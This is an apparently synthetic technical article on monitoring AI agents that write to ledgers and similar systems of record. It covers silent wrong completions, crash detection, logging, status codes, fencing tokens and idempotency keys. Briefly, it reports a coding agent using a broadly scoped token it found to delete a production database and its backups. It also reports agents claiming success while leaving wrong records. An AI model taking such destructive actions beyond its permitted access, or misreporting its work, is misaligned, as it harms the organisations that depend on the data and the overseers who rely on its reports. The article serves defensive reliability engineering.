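# Monitoring AI agents that write to systems of record: telling wrong results from crashed runs

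## Why a wrong record and a crashed run need different checks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, some of which change data. An organisation can connect such an agent to the databases it depends on, such as a ledger, a customer file or a patient record. The agent can then fail by crashing partway through a run, or by finishing normally and leaving a wrong record. Crashes usually produce an error message but wrong records usually don't, so a company that watches only for crashes may not learn of a wrong record until, for example, a supplier reports that it hasn't been paid.

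### Agents, runs and systems of record

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model interacting with a *harness*, the ordinary program code around it. The harness sends the model its instructions and the history so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request for an action, such as a database write. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the history and prompts the model again, until the task ends. A programmer fixes the order of steps in conventional software beforehand, but an agent's steps depend on this exchange, and the same opening prompt can lead to different steps on different runs. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence that an agent will work next time than it would be for a script.

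A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task (many products call it a session). A *failed run* is one that broke off or was stopped before it reached a normal end, such as a crash. A *wrong completion* is a run that ended normally but left the database in a state other than the one the task required, whether or not the agent says the task was done. If the agent does say so, the wrong completion is also a *false success*.

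A *system of record* is the database that an organisation treats as authoritative for a given kind of fact. O'Reilly's *Derived Data*, a part of the textbook *Designing Data-Intensive Applications*, also calls it a "source of truth", and The Open Group's *System of Record*, an entry in an IT standard, uses the term "authoritative source data". A company's ledger, for example, is the system of record for what the company owes. If a monthly report differs from the ledger, people correct the report. This convention is sensible because one copy has to take precedence, but it removes one of the ordinary ways of noticing that the ledger is wrong.

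### How an error in an authoritative database spreads

Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects stored data, says that bad data "propagates". Other records copy references to it and later transactions build on it, which makes a clean restoration from backup harder. If the amount on a supplier invoice is entered too high, one edit fixes it an hour later. After the weekly payment run, the company has to get money back from the supplier, and after the tax return is filed, it has to amend the return too.

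*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes how errors spread between systems. When one system delivers wrong information to another, the sender's failure becomes an external fault for the receiver, which then produces errors of its own, even though it may be working perfectly. The paper defines trust as "accepted dependence" and adds that the acceptance may be unthinking. On its account, the less a system does to cope with another's failures, the more it trusts that system. By this measure, people and programs trust systems of record a great deal, because those systems exist mostly so that others don't have to check the information again.

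American death records are an example that doesn't involve AI. The Social Security Administration (SSA) keeps a master database of Social Security numbers and uses it as its official source of death information, according to the SSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration’s Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026). The database sometimes lists living people as dead. The SSA shares its death data with other federal agencies and with certified users such as banks and credit bureaus. According to the Social Security Advisory Board, a living person listed as dead can have a bank account closed or be refused a loan or a job. The bank in such a case makes no mistake of its own, because it has every reason to believe the wrong entry.

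### Two separate questions

For any run, an organisation needs to ask both whether the run ended normally and whether the record is right. The two answers often differ for an agent. People treat these as one question because the answers mostly agree for a simple script.

Avižienis and colleagues provide terms for distinguishing a wrong record from a crashed run. In a *content failure*, the system delivers wrong information, and in a *timing failure*, it delivers information too early or too late. When both content and timing are wrong, they call it a *halt failure* if the system's activity stops and an *erratic failure* if the system keeps running but produces something like babble. They also call a failure *signalled* if some mechanism detects it and raises an alarm, and *unsignalled* otherwise. The alarm can itself fail by going off when nothing is wrong or staying quiet when something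 is.

A crashed run is a halt failure, and it is normally signalled because the harness raises an error and the run's status changes. A wrong completion is a content failure, and it is unsignalled unless somebody has built a check for it. These pairings are common but not guaranteed. A run can crash without a signal if the machine that should report the crash fails at the same time. Some content failures are signalled, as when a ledger rejects any invoice whose lines don't add up to its total.

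The taxonomy also defines *fail-stop* systems, which, to an acceptable extent, fail only by halting. This is useful because a stopped system delivers no wrong answers. Agents are not fail-stop, and even if one were, its crashes would still need attention, because a run that halts after two of its three writes leaves those two in the ledger. Avižienis and colleagues call an error that is present but undetected a *latent* error. A half-written invoice that nobody has looked at yet is an example.

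Most off-the-shelf monitoring covers only how the run ended. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, points out that monitoring systems count a web request as a success if the reply arrives in time with an "OK" status code, even if its content is fabricated. The status labels of agent products have the same limitation. Tinyfishie's *When Web Agents Fail*, a vendor's guide to its own web agent, warns customers that the status COMPLETED means only that the infrastructure finished without an error, and that the price field the agent was meant to fetch may be empty.

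Checking that every stage of a process runs smoothly doesn't help either. Google's *Data Processing Pipelines* describes a stage that adds a field to the data and relies on a later job to process it. The later job isn't set up to handle the field and drops it. Both jobs show as healthy, but the user never sees the data. Google therefore recommends separate targets for whether data arrives on time and whether it is correct. One example of a correctness target is that no more than 0.1% of invoices are incorrect per quarter.

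Chen and colleagues found 255 bugs in the bug reports of four open-source agent projects that appear only when the model responds in a particular way. In 108 of them, the agent seemed to run normally but produced a wrong result without any warning. In 71, the session crashed. The rest were visible error messages, loops and hangs. The mix varied widely by project. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had 56 silent errors and 2 crashes, while LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, had 5 silent errors and 37 crashes. These are counts of reports that users filed and discussed, so they don't show how often agents fail silently or crash. They probably understate silent errors, since somebody has to notice a problem before reporting it.

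*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent system that Wu runs, which has 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while the tests and checks kept passing through most of the incidents. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu studied only one system and deliberately excluded obvious crashes, so the figures can't give a ratio of silent failures to crashes. But they suggest that adding more health checks is unlikely to solve the problem of silent failures.

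### A day of 1,000 invoices

Suppose a company has an agent enter 1,000 supplier invoices a day into its ledger, one run per invoice. On one day, 960 runs end normally. Of these, 930 leave a correct record and 30 leave a wrong one, for example with the pre-tax amount instead of the total. Of the 40 runs that crash, 25 had written nothing, 10 had written a complete and correct record, and 5 had written part of one.

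| | Record right | Record wrong, partial or missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run ended normally** | 930 | 30 (all wrong) | 960 |
| **Run crashed** | 10 | 30 (25 missing, 5 partial) | 40 |
| **Total** | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The 10 complete records in the bottom row come from runs that crashed after the agent's last write but before they could close, for instance because the connection to the model dropped.

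The 5 partial records depend on how the software groups its writes. A database can bundle several writes into a *transaction*, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. Without one, a crash between two writes leaves the earlier write in place. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) tested for this in code written by language models. They stopped each program at every point where it was about to touch a database, write a file or send an email, then restarted it, as a person on duty might, and checked what it left behind. They used two settings of a common Python database library, one that opens a transaction automatically and one that doesn't. Of the database code that survived every crash under the automatic setting, 54% left the data half-updated under the other. Some of that code contained blocks that look like transactions but don't open one. The experiment tested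 code that models wrote, not agents entering invoices by tool call, but the hazard is the same for those agents, because a library default that nobody at the company chose can determine whether a crash leaves half an invoice.

The company's dashboard shows a completion rate of 96%, which is accurate but covers only the rows of the table, that is, whether each run finished. If someone also checks the ledger, they will find a right record for 940 of the 1,000 invoices. The company cares most about this figure, but it doesn't separate the missing, half-entered and wrong records among the other 60. Nobody can work out the number of wrong records from either figure, or from both together. Subtracting 940 from 960 suggests 20 wrong completions, but there are 30, because 10 of the 940 right records came from runs that crashed.

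Counting entries does no better. The ledger contains 975 entries, including partial ones, so comparing that count with the 1,000 invoices received would reveal only the 25 missing entries. An alarm on every crashed run would catch only 30 of the 60 invoices that need attention, and it would also go off for 10 that are fine. The company's 30 wrong records in 1,000 are 30 times the 0.1% that Google uses as its example of a correctness target, even though the dashboard looks respectable that day.

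Retrying all 40 crashed runs fixes only the 25 missing invoices, even if every retry ends normally and enters a complete, correct record. The 10 invoices that were already in the ledger are now there twice, and the company may pay them twice. The 5 partial entries may be worse than before, with a full record next to a fragment of the same invoice, or new lines added to old ones. The dashboard now shows every invoice as completed, but the number with exactly one correct record and nothing else has risen only from 940 to 955. The 30 wrong completions are unchanged because nobody had a reason to retry them.

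If the company first checks what each crashed run wrote, it can retry the 25, leave the 10 alone and repair the 5, which gets it to 970. Handling crashes more carefully can't raise that number, because the remaining 30 invoices belong to runs that never crashed.

The company should track how runs end, even though checking all 1,000 records against the right answers would find all 60 problems. Establishing that a record is right takes work, often the same work the agent was supposed to save, and a company that already had the right answer for each invoice would hardly need the agent. The status of a run is available immediately, with no extra work. It also helps the company decide how to fix a problem. If an invoice is missing because the run crashed, the company probably needs to try again, whereas a wrong invoice from a run that ended normally may be due to a misunderstanding that the agent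 will repeat.

### What to do in each case

The company should accept the 930 right records from normal runs as they are. But at the time they look exactly like the 30 wrong ones, so the company accepts all 960 except those its checks flag.

The 30 wrong records need to be corrected, because running the agent again could add a second record and leave the wrong one in place. The correction also has to reach any system that has already copied the error, and it should include a note of what went wrong. People find this hard even without agents. The SSA Office of Inspector General reviewed the files of 175 living beneficiaries whom the SSA had recorded as dead before correcting the error. Staff had followed the agency's policy in 95 cases. In 78 they had not properly documented why the death entry was made or removed, and in 2 they had not updated the payment record to reinstate benefits. An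 organisation that does not properly document its corrections learns little about where its errors come from.

The company should retry only the 25 crashed runs that wrote nothing. It should leave the 10 complete records as they are, and a person or a program has to finish or remove the 5 partial ones. The dashboard labels all 40 runs "crashed", so the company has to find out what each run wrote before retrying it.

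## Recording each run and classifying how it ended

To find out what each of the 40 crashed runs wrote, someone has to match the runs to entries in the ledger. If nobody recorded the links at the time, a clerk has to compare invoices and entries by supplier, amount and date, which fails whenever the agent misread one of the three. A good log removes most of that work and also shows how each run ended.

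### What to log

The company should record the following for every run:

- a run identifier, which the harness also attaches to every write, for example in an extra column of the ledger
- the credential that the agent used
- the versions of the model, the prompt and the tools
- the source document, here the scanned invoice
- each tool call, with its time, its inputs and the reply
- the values in each affected row before and after the write
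- the reason the run stopped

The company can use the run identifier to list the entries a crashed run made, or to find the scan and tool calls behind a suspicious entry. With the old row values, it can undo one change without restoring a backup, which would also undo everyone else's work since the backup was made.

The agent needs its own credential. If it uses an accounts clerk's login, the ledger won't show which of them made an entry.

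Versions matter because agents tend to repeat their mistakes. If a new prompt leads the agent to enter pre-tax amounts, the company can use the version field to find other entries to check. A single version number may not be enough, though. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, customers can change the tools partway through a session without creating a new version of the agent, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*. They can also choose a different model or different instructions for one session when they create it. Two runs of the same version may therefore have used different models, so the log should contain each run's actual settings.

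Agent services already record much of this list. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes a viewer that shows every tool call with its inputs and results, each tool's failures and the session's cost, and customers can download the events. But the viewer shows what a ledger row contained only if a tool returned it. Deleting a session permanently deletes its events, so the company should copy them elsewhere first.

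### Why the database's change log is better evidence

The agent's own log can have gaps, and they tend to fall where something went wrong. For example, according to *Agent error handling*, a part of the documentation for Google's open-source AI application toolkit Genkit, when a tool returns an error, Genkit drops that whole round of tool calls from the saved history, including any that succeeded. It does this because a conversation with a model can't end on an unanswered tool request. Suppose the agent requests a new invoice entry and a lookup of the supplier's bank details in the same round, and only the lookup fails. The entry is now in the ledger but not in the saved history. If someone resumes the run from that history, the model may well call the tool to create the entry again.

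Crashes can also leave gaps in the record. CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, published advice on monitoring agents that recommends keeping a *trace*, or timeline of every model call and tool call, for each session. Under this advice, a tool call should never wait for its trace to reach the monitoring system. Trace events collect in memory and go out in batches, and if the monitoring system is down, the company loses the events while the agent carries on. This is reasonable for debugging, but a crash also wipes the memory, so the company is most likely to lose the events it most needs, the last ones before the crash. The same advice includes a separate append-only record of every tool call, to which programs can add entries but not change or remove them. For writes to a ledger, the harness should save an entry in this record before it sends the write, even if this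 takes slightly longer.

Most databases log the changes they commit, to recover after a crash or keep copies up to date. An entry in this log means that the change took effect, whereas an entry in the agent's log may mean only that the agent requested it. The database's log also includes writes made outside the agent's usual tools, for example through a command line, and it doesn't depend on the agent's process continuing to run. If the two logs show different changes, the company should rely on the database's log and investigate the discrepancy.

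The change log can't replace the agent's log, because it doesn't show which scan the agent was reading or what the agent was trying to do. Depending on its settings, it may also leave out the old values or the account that made the change, and many databases discard the older parts to save space. The company has to check these settings before it needs the log. The change log is also evidence only of what the ledger contains, so if the agent entered the wrong amount, the log will show that wrong amount.

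The agent should not have write access to either log or to the backups, because it can destroy them without bad intentions. In April 2026, a single nine-second call by a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, and the backups on the same storage volume, according to the founder's account in NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026). Ta Nea's *Αδιανόητο* (2026) reported that the hosting provider, Railway, restored all the data two days later from internal emergency backups.

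The recovery depended on copies that the agent's command couldn't erase. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine that covered the customer's entire account. Railway's system treated the call like one from any deployment script. Railway already offered narrower tokens that gave access to a single project. In the invoice example, the agent's account needs permission to add and correct invoice entries, but not to delete tables, edit logs or reach the backup store.

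### Detecting that a run has crashed

A run that ends normally can record its own ending. A crashed run often can't, because the program that would have written the record is the one that stopped. A separate program, the supervisor, has to notice the crash. It usually does so like this:

1. While the run is alive, the harness sends the supervisor a short message at regular intervals, say every ten seconds. This message is a *heartbeat*.
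2. The supervisor restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches a fixed limit, say one minute, the supervisor declares the run dead. The limit is the *timeout*.
3. The run also holds a *lease* on its invoice, which is the exclusive right to work on it for a limited time. The harness keeps renewing the lease while the run continues. After a crash the lease expires, and the supervisor can release the invoice to another run.

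The lease needs a time limit because a computer that crashes, loses its connection or pauses would otherwise keep its exclusive access indefinitely, according to O'Reilly's *Patterns of Distributed Systems*.

A heartbeat shows that the harness is running, but not that the agent is making progress. If the agent repeats the same failed search a hundred times, the heartbeats still arrive on schedule. The harness therefore also needs a cap on the number of steps, and CNCF recommends that it block identical consecutive tool calls.

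The supervisor can't be certain that a silent run has crashed, because a very slow machine or a network that loses messages can produce the same silence. A longer silence is stronger evidence of a crash, but it isn't proof unless there is a known upper limit on how long a message can take. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that without such a limit, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of computers will reach agreement if even one of them might crash. In 1996 Chandra and Toueg showed that agreement becomes possible if the computers have a crash detector, even an unreliable one, as long as it makes only certain kinds of mistakes.

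No choice of timeout prevents all mistakes. A short timeout will cause the supervisor to mark slow runs as crashed, while a long one leaves invoices from crashed runs untouched for longer. The company therefore has to limit the damage when the supervisor misjudges a run.

The main danger is a run that freezes and later resumes. BEE's *Fencing Tokens*, an engineering guide, lists several ways a program can freeze without crashing. The language runtime may pause the program to free memory, or an operator may move its virtual machine to other hardware. Meanwhile, the lease expires and another run takes over the invoice. When the frozen run resumes, nothing shows that time has passed, so it continues and writes to the ledger.

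A *fencing token* prevents this late write. It is a number that increases each time a client gets the lease, and every write must include it. The guide credits the idea to a 2016 blog post by Martin Kleppmann, and the documentation of Hazelcast, a data platform, gives an example. Client 1 gets the lock with token 1, stalls, and loses the lock because its heartbeats stop. Client 2 then gets the lock with a higher token and passes it to the storage service. When client 1 resumes and tries to write with token 1, the service rejects the write because it has already received a higher number. For invoices, this prevents the first run from adding a second entry after its replacement has recorded the invoice.

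The token has to be checked where the data is stored, because a client can't reliably tell whether its own lease has expired. etcd, a database that programs use to coordinate with each other, comes with a demonstration in which the storage program does this check. A company that buys its accounting software may be unable to add such a check, but it can send all the agent's writes through a small gateway program that checks the token, provided the agent has no other route to the ledger.

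The ledger can reject the old token only after it has received the new one, so the replacement run should register its token before doing anything else. Fencing also doesn't affect writes that the first run made before it froze.

### A list of endings

A dashboard that shows only "finished" or "crashed" gives the company too little to act on. A post on the engineering blog tianpan.co proposes that every run should end with exactly one value from a fixed list, so that monitoring software can count endings without interpreting free text. The following list suits an agent that writes to a ledger:

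| Ending | What happened | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed** | The agent finished and gave a final answer | Check the record like any other |
| **Gave up** | The agent couldn't do the task and says so, for example because the scan is illegible | Get a better scan, or have a person enter the invoice |
| **Refused** | The model declined, or a safety filter blocked its reply | Read the reason; change the instructions or pass the invoice to a person |
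| **Out of budget** | The run reached its limit on steps, time or money | Look for a loop; if there is none, raise the limit or split the task |
| **Tool unavailable** | A service that the agent needed didn't respond | Wait until the service is back, then retry |
| **Invalid output** | The agent's answer didn't fit the required format | Retry once; if it happens again, simplify the format |
| **Environment crashed** | The machine, the container or a connection stopped | Find the cause, then retry |
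| **Cancelled** | A person or program stopped the run | Ask why before restarting |
| **Waiting for a person** | The run has paused for an answer or an approval | Assign the question to someone, with a deadline |

In every row except "completed", the next action comes after checking what the run has already written. An agent that gives up on page three of an invoice may have entered pages one and two, and the ending doesn't show this. An idempotency key, an identifier that stops a service from repeating a write, makes some retries safer.

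"Gave up" and "refused" are usually *honest failures*, in which the agent reports that it didn't do the task. These are much less of a problem than a wrong record, so the company shouldn't set targets that push the agent to avoid them. The last row covers paused runs, which haven't strictly ended because they may continue. The list includes them because they can otherwise look finished.

The blog post adds two rules. First, if a run ends without a valid reason, the system should label it "abandoned", raise an alarm, and never count it as completed, because an agent that drifts off task and stops produces no error. Second, the program running the agent's loop should record the reason itself, because it can identify the limit it enforced or the tool that failed. Nobody should have to guess later from the turn count. If that program crashes, it can't record the reason, so the supervisor has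 to record "environment crashed" when the lease expires and correct the record if the run turns out to be active.

The example day has only two kinds of ending, but on a more typical day the mix of endings would itself be useful. An increase in "tool unavailable" points to a problem with a service the agent depends on, while an increase in "out of budget" may mean that the invoices have become harder or that a new prompt has made the agent less efficient.

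### Status codes in current products

Products divide up endings in different ways, and most of them combine some that the company needs to keep apart.

H Company, which sells agents that operate web browsers and desktops, separates three signals. The session's status shows whether it completed, failed or timed out. If it failed or timed out, an error code gives the reason, such as a crashed browser or an answer in the wrong format. If it finished normally, the agent also reports an outcome: success, partial, infeasible or blocked. H Company calls the outcome the agent's self-assessment, "not a verified ground truth", and tells customers to validate the answer itself when the stakes are high. This design is good because it keeps the agent's opinion separate from the facts about the session.

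H Company tells customers to retry a request unchanged if the environment crashed, because nothing was wrong with the request. This is fine if the agent was looking up the price of a laptop, but not if it had already written to a ledger before the crash.

Genkit uses "failed" for a broken tool, a reply that a safety filter blocked and an output that doesn't fit the format, so a developer has to read the attached error to tell these apart. It uses "aborted" both when the caller cancels a run and when the run reaches a limit, and "expired" when a background run's worker process died. Genkit supports Go, where programs usually check a separate error value after each call. But when an agent's turn fails or a run hits its turn limit, Genkit leaves that value empty and puts the error inside the output, so a program that makes only the usual check will treat the run as a success.

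Gleap, a maker of customer-support software, classifies runs that reached their cost limit separately from runs that failed, because the two need different fixes. It counts a handover to a person as a success, and it warns that a run that has been waiting for days is usually waiting on a question nobody noticed. Its label for a finished job, "resolved", means only that the agent judged the job done.

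A session in Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents has one of four statuses: running, rescheduling, idle or terminated. A session becomes idle when it finishes its work or is waiting for someone to approve a tool call, so the status alone can't show whether the work is done. "Terminated" covers both unrecoverable errors and sessions that someone archived, so it doesn't distinguish a crash from routine housekeeping.

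Anthropic reports the reason for stopping separately, which resolves some of this. Anthropic's *Session event stream* lists three reasons for going idle: the agent ended its turn, a tool call needs an answer, or the session reached its budget. But the reason is "end_turn" both when a run finishes by itself and when a person interrupts the agent halfway through. An invoice run that a clerk stopped after the first of three lines would therefore look complete. To tell the difference, the company has to search the session's events for an interruption.

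Software that connects to such a service adds its own interpretation of a session's status. Apache Airflow's *Source code for airflow.providers.anthropic.hooks.anthropic* connects Anthropic's service to Airflow, a widely used program for scheduling data jobs. It stops waiting when a session becomes idle or terminated, and a comment in the code describes idle as "done, for an autonomous run". This is true only if the agent never has to ask for approval. The code does name the budget stop separately, and it lists "interrupted" among the evaluation results that count as failures.

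Each model reply may also have a stop reason, such as "length" when the reply reached its maximum size, but this describes only one step of the run. A reply cut off at step 14 doesn't show whether the agent had recovered by step 40, so the company shouldn't use the last reply's stop reason to record how the run ended.

### How crashes distort error rates

Once the company has classified its runs, it has to decide which count towards the agent's error rate. MASEval's *Exception Handling*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing agents, recommends counting errors that the agent caused and excluding those that the infrastructure caused. In its example, the toolkit scores only 92 of 100 tasks, and 60 succeed, so the success rate is 65.2% (60 out of 92) instead of 60%.

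Leaving out the other 8 tasks amounts to assuming they would have succeeded about as often as the rest. The rate would be 60% if all 8 had failed and 68% if all 8 had succeeded. Whether 65.2% is a fair estimate depends on what kind of tasks crash.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that gives some evidence on this. The company ran it after finding that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line, didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents worked. The test specifies how much memory and processing power each task should get. Anthropic's system treated this amount as both a guarantee and a hard limit, so it shut down any container that went over, even for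 a moment. The leaderboard's system allowed containers to go over briefly.

Anthropic then ran the test under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, the same harness and the same tasks. These are the results it reported:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict (1x the specification)** | 5.8% | Baseline |
| **Three times the specification** | 2.1% | No clear difference from the baseline (p = 0.40) |
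| **No limit** | 0.5% | 6 percentage points above the baseline (p < 0.01) |

Raising the resource limit from the strict setting to three times the specification cut infrastructure errors by almost two-thirds but hardly changed the success rate. Anthropic found that most tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, because the agent wasn't heading toward a correct solution when it ran out of resources. If MASEval's 8 unscored tasks were like these, the true success rate would be closer to 60% than to 65.2%.

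Above three times the specification, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points, so fewer crashes can account for less than half of the gain. Anthropic says the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy tests. The looser limits therefore slightly changed what the test measured.

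The direction of the effect was the same across several Anthropic models, though its size varied. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, Anthropic varied the memory across 227 problems with 10 attempts each. Five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, which Anthropic attributes to the tasks needing fewer resources. Anthropic advises being sceptical of differences of less than 3 points between agents unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. These results come from coding tests, so the exact numbers won't apply to invoices.

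A Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model shows why it is risky to exclude crashes. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models succeed by writing the calculation themselves with the basic tools already there. The system would record the crash as an infrastructure failure, but the agent's choice caused it. If the testers leave such crashes out, a wasteful agent gets the same score as a careful one, or a higher score if it tends to crash on the hardest tasks.

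MASEval's rules have the same weakness. They count a failure against the agent only if it happens before a tool accepts the agent's input, and classify later failures as infrastructure failures. If an agent sends a valid but needlessly large query that then times out, the failure doesn't count against it. By default, the toolkit also excludes tasks that exceed their deadline, even though an agent stuck in a loop will exceed any deadline.

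Counting every crash against the agent, however, would understate its accuracy. If the company tries two models on different days and the network fails on one of those days, the model running that day will look worse. The company should therefore report both rates, the number of runs it excluded, and how those runs ended. On the example day, 940 of 1,000 invoices have a right record (94.0%). Among the 960 runs that ended normally, 930 left a right record (96.9%). The first rate describes the service the company gets, and the second is closer to the agent's accuracy when nothing interrupts it.

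The gap between the two figures is worth investigating. If a power cut stopped all 40 crashed runs at the same moment, the 96.9% is probably a fair estimate for those invoices too. If the 40 runs crashed because very long invoices filled the machine's memory, the 96.9% applies only to invoices of ordinary length, and the company should count the agent's failure on long ones as an error. To find the cause, the company can rerun the crashed invoices on a copy of the ledger, once with the same memory and once with more. If they crash again with the same memory but succeed with more, a shortage of memory is the likely cause, and the company can then decide whether to buy more or change how the agent reads long documents.

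## Finding out what an interrupted run wrote

Suppose the agent sends the ledger a request to create an invoice entry, and the harness stops waiting after thirty seconds without a reply. The ledger may have created the entry, or it may never have received the request. The write has an *unknown outcome*, meaning that the caller can't tell whether it took effect because no reply arrived in time. A crash leaves the company in the same position if the run had sent a write but hadn't yet recorded the reply.

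### Why different outcomes look the same

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, lists five things that may have happened to such a write:

| State | What happened to the request | What the ledger contains right after the timeout |
|---|---|---|
| **Absent** | The ledger never carried it out | Nothing |
| **Committed** | The ledger carried it out, but the reply got lost | One entry |
| **Late** | The request is still on its way and will take effect later | Nothing yet |
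| **Partial** | The ledger carried out some of it | Part of an entry |
| **Duplicated** | The ledger carried it out more than once | Two or more entries |

A timeout means only that no reply came before the deadline, so the harness can't tell from it whether the write was committed, never happened or may still go through. A batch of writes that stopped halfway can also time out. A duplicated write may produce no error. If the network delivers one request twice, the agent gets an ordinary success message and has no reason to check for a duplicate.

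Error codes don't always show whether a write happened. A web service can return code 500, the general server error, when it failed either before the write or just after it. But if the ledger rejects a request because a field has the wrong name or because the agent has sent too many requests, it hasn't written anything, and the agent can correct the request or try again later.

### Blind retries and read-backs

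The simplest response to a timeout is to send the request again. This works if the first request never takes effect, but it creates a second entry if the first one already has or soon will.

Red Hat, a software company, describes on its blog an agent built with LangChain that asked a ticketing system to open a support ticket. The system opened the ticket but its reply timed out, so LangChain retried, and the same thing happened again. By 6 AM there were 43 duplicate tickets, each of which had triggered an automatic email to a customer. Red Hat doesn't name the organisation, and it sells the kind of infrastructure it recommends as the remedy, so the story is only an illustration. Its diagnosis is still plausible. It says the retry code worked as intended, but nothing in the surrounding systems kept track of whether the first request had succeeded.

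A better method is to look before retrying. A *read-back* is a fresh query of the database, made after a write, to see what it now holds. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put this check into a *wrapper*, a small program between the agent and its tools. It works like this:

1. The wrapper sends the write and waits for the reply.
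2. If the reply is a clear success or a clear failure, the wrapper passes it on.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper waits briefly and queries the database for the intended result.
4. If the result is there, the wrapper reports success. If the query is inconclusive, it waits and checks again. It repeats the write only if the query shows that the result is missing.

For an invoice, the query has to check that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount. A query that checks only whether a row exists would accept a half-written record.

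Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulated environment, with one small model and 300 runs. At the highest fault level, where each call had a 35% chance of timing out after it was sent, the agent made duplicate writes in 76% of the invoice runs without the wrapper and in 20% with it. The share of runs that produced the required invoice record rose only from 96% to 100%, so checking only for that record would have missed most of the benefit.

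The comparison makes the wrapper look more useful than it is, because the agent without it was told to retry failed calls without checking first. Li tested a similar wrapper on four models that were allowed to check first. It made almost no difference to the three stronger models. For the weakest, the share of tasks in which every write happened exactly once rose from 59% to 62%.

Mansoor and colleagues also tried a version that checked but never retried. On a customer-activation task, it completed about 80% of runs, against 72% for the full wrapper, and made fewer duplicates. They suggest that each retry is another chance for something to go wrong. If a company has people to review doubtful cases, checking and then stopping may be the better default for writes that aren't urgent.

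Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that the wrapper can't help if the query returns old or incomplete information. This is common, because many systems answer queries from a copy of the data or a search index that runs seconds or minutes behind. In Li's tests, when only the reply had been lost and the agent checked before resending, it created a duplicate in 0.8% of cases where the query results were up to date and in 13.4% of cases where they lagged. Read-backs of a ledger should therefore go to the main database rather than a reporting copy.

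### Why checking can't rule out a late write

An up-to-date query still can't find a write that hasn't happened yet. Li proves that this defeats every recovery policy that relies only on checking, unless there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive.

Suppose a write adds a new entry each time the ledger receives it and can't carry an identifier to prevent this. The write times out, and the ledger either never carries it out (world A) or carries it out after a delay δ (world B). Queries may lag behind the ledger by a time λ. Suppose also that a policy acts only on what it can observe and, in world A, always gets the invoice entered within a time T after the timeout. Li's first proposition is that if δ is greater than T + λ, any such policy is certain to create a duplicate in world B.

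The proof has four steps:

1. In world A, the only way to get the invoice entered is to send the request again, so the policy must do this by t₀ + T.
2. Until then, worlds A and B look identical. Both have produced a timeout, and every query in both comes back empty.
3. Since the policy acts only on what it observes, it also sends the request again in world B.
4. The delayed request then arrives, and the ledger has two entries.

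Suppose a write times out at 10:00 and, under its policy, the company always enters missing invoices by 10:10. If the original request reaches the ledger at 10:20, the company will have two entries, however often it checked in those ten minutes. A more capable model would do no better, because the original entry is not yet in the ledger at 10:10.

The proof assumes that the policy always completes the task in world A. An agent that sometimes stops and asks a person can avoid the duplicate, but some invoices have to wait for that person. The company can also avoid the problem if it knows that no request takes effect more than, say, two minutes after the timeout. It can then wait two minutes plus the query lag, check once, and safely retry if the entry is missing. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

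### How idempotency keys prevent duplicates

An *idempotency key* is an identifier that the caller sends with a write so that the service performs the write at most once, even if the caller repeats the request. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without writing again.

Li's second proposition is that keys are enough if the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The caller then only has to resend the request with the same key until a reply arrives.

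This works in all five states. If the first request is absent, the retry creates the entry. If it is committed, the retry fetches the lost reply. If it is late, whichever copy arrives first creates the entry and the other does nothing. A partial batch continues from where it stopped, and a copy that the network delivers twice has no further effect. In every case, at most one copy takes effect because all copies have the same key, and at least one does because the caller keeps sending until it gets a reply.

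The caller doesn't need to know which state it is in. But the guarantee covers only how many times the write happens, so if the agent misread the amount, the ledger will still contain one entry with the wrong amount.

#### Where keys stop working

Services limit how long they store a key. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, part of the payment company's documentation, keys can be removed once they are at least 24 hours old, and a request that reuses a removed key counts as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes for its billing service. If a run crashes on Friday evening and someone retries it on Monday, the key may no longer prevent a duplicate write. The company should resolve crashed runs quickly and do a read-back before any retry outside the window. By then a late request will usually have arrived, so the read-back is also more reliable than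 one done just after the crash.

A company that controls its own ledger can avoid the expiry problem by adding a column for the key and having the database reject any second entry with the same value. The database must write the key and the entry in a single transaction. If it stored the key first and crashed before creating the entry, it would reject every retry as a duplicate, and the invoice would never be recorded.

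The key has to stay the same across every attempt at one write and differ between separate writes. A key based on the run identifier fails because a replacement run would have a new identifier. A key based on the invoice number as the agent read it fails if the second run reads a digit differently. The company can instead combine the number it gave the scan on arrival with the name of the step, such as "scan 48213, create entry".

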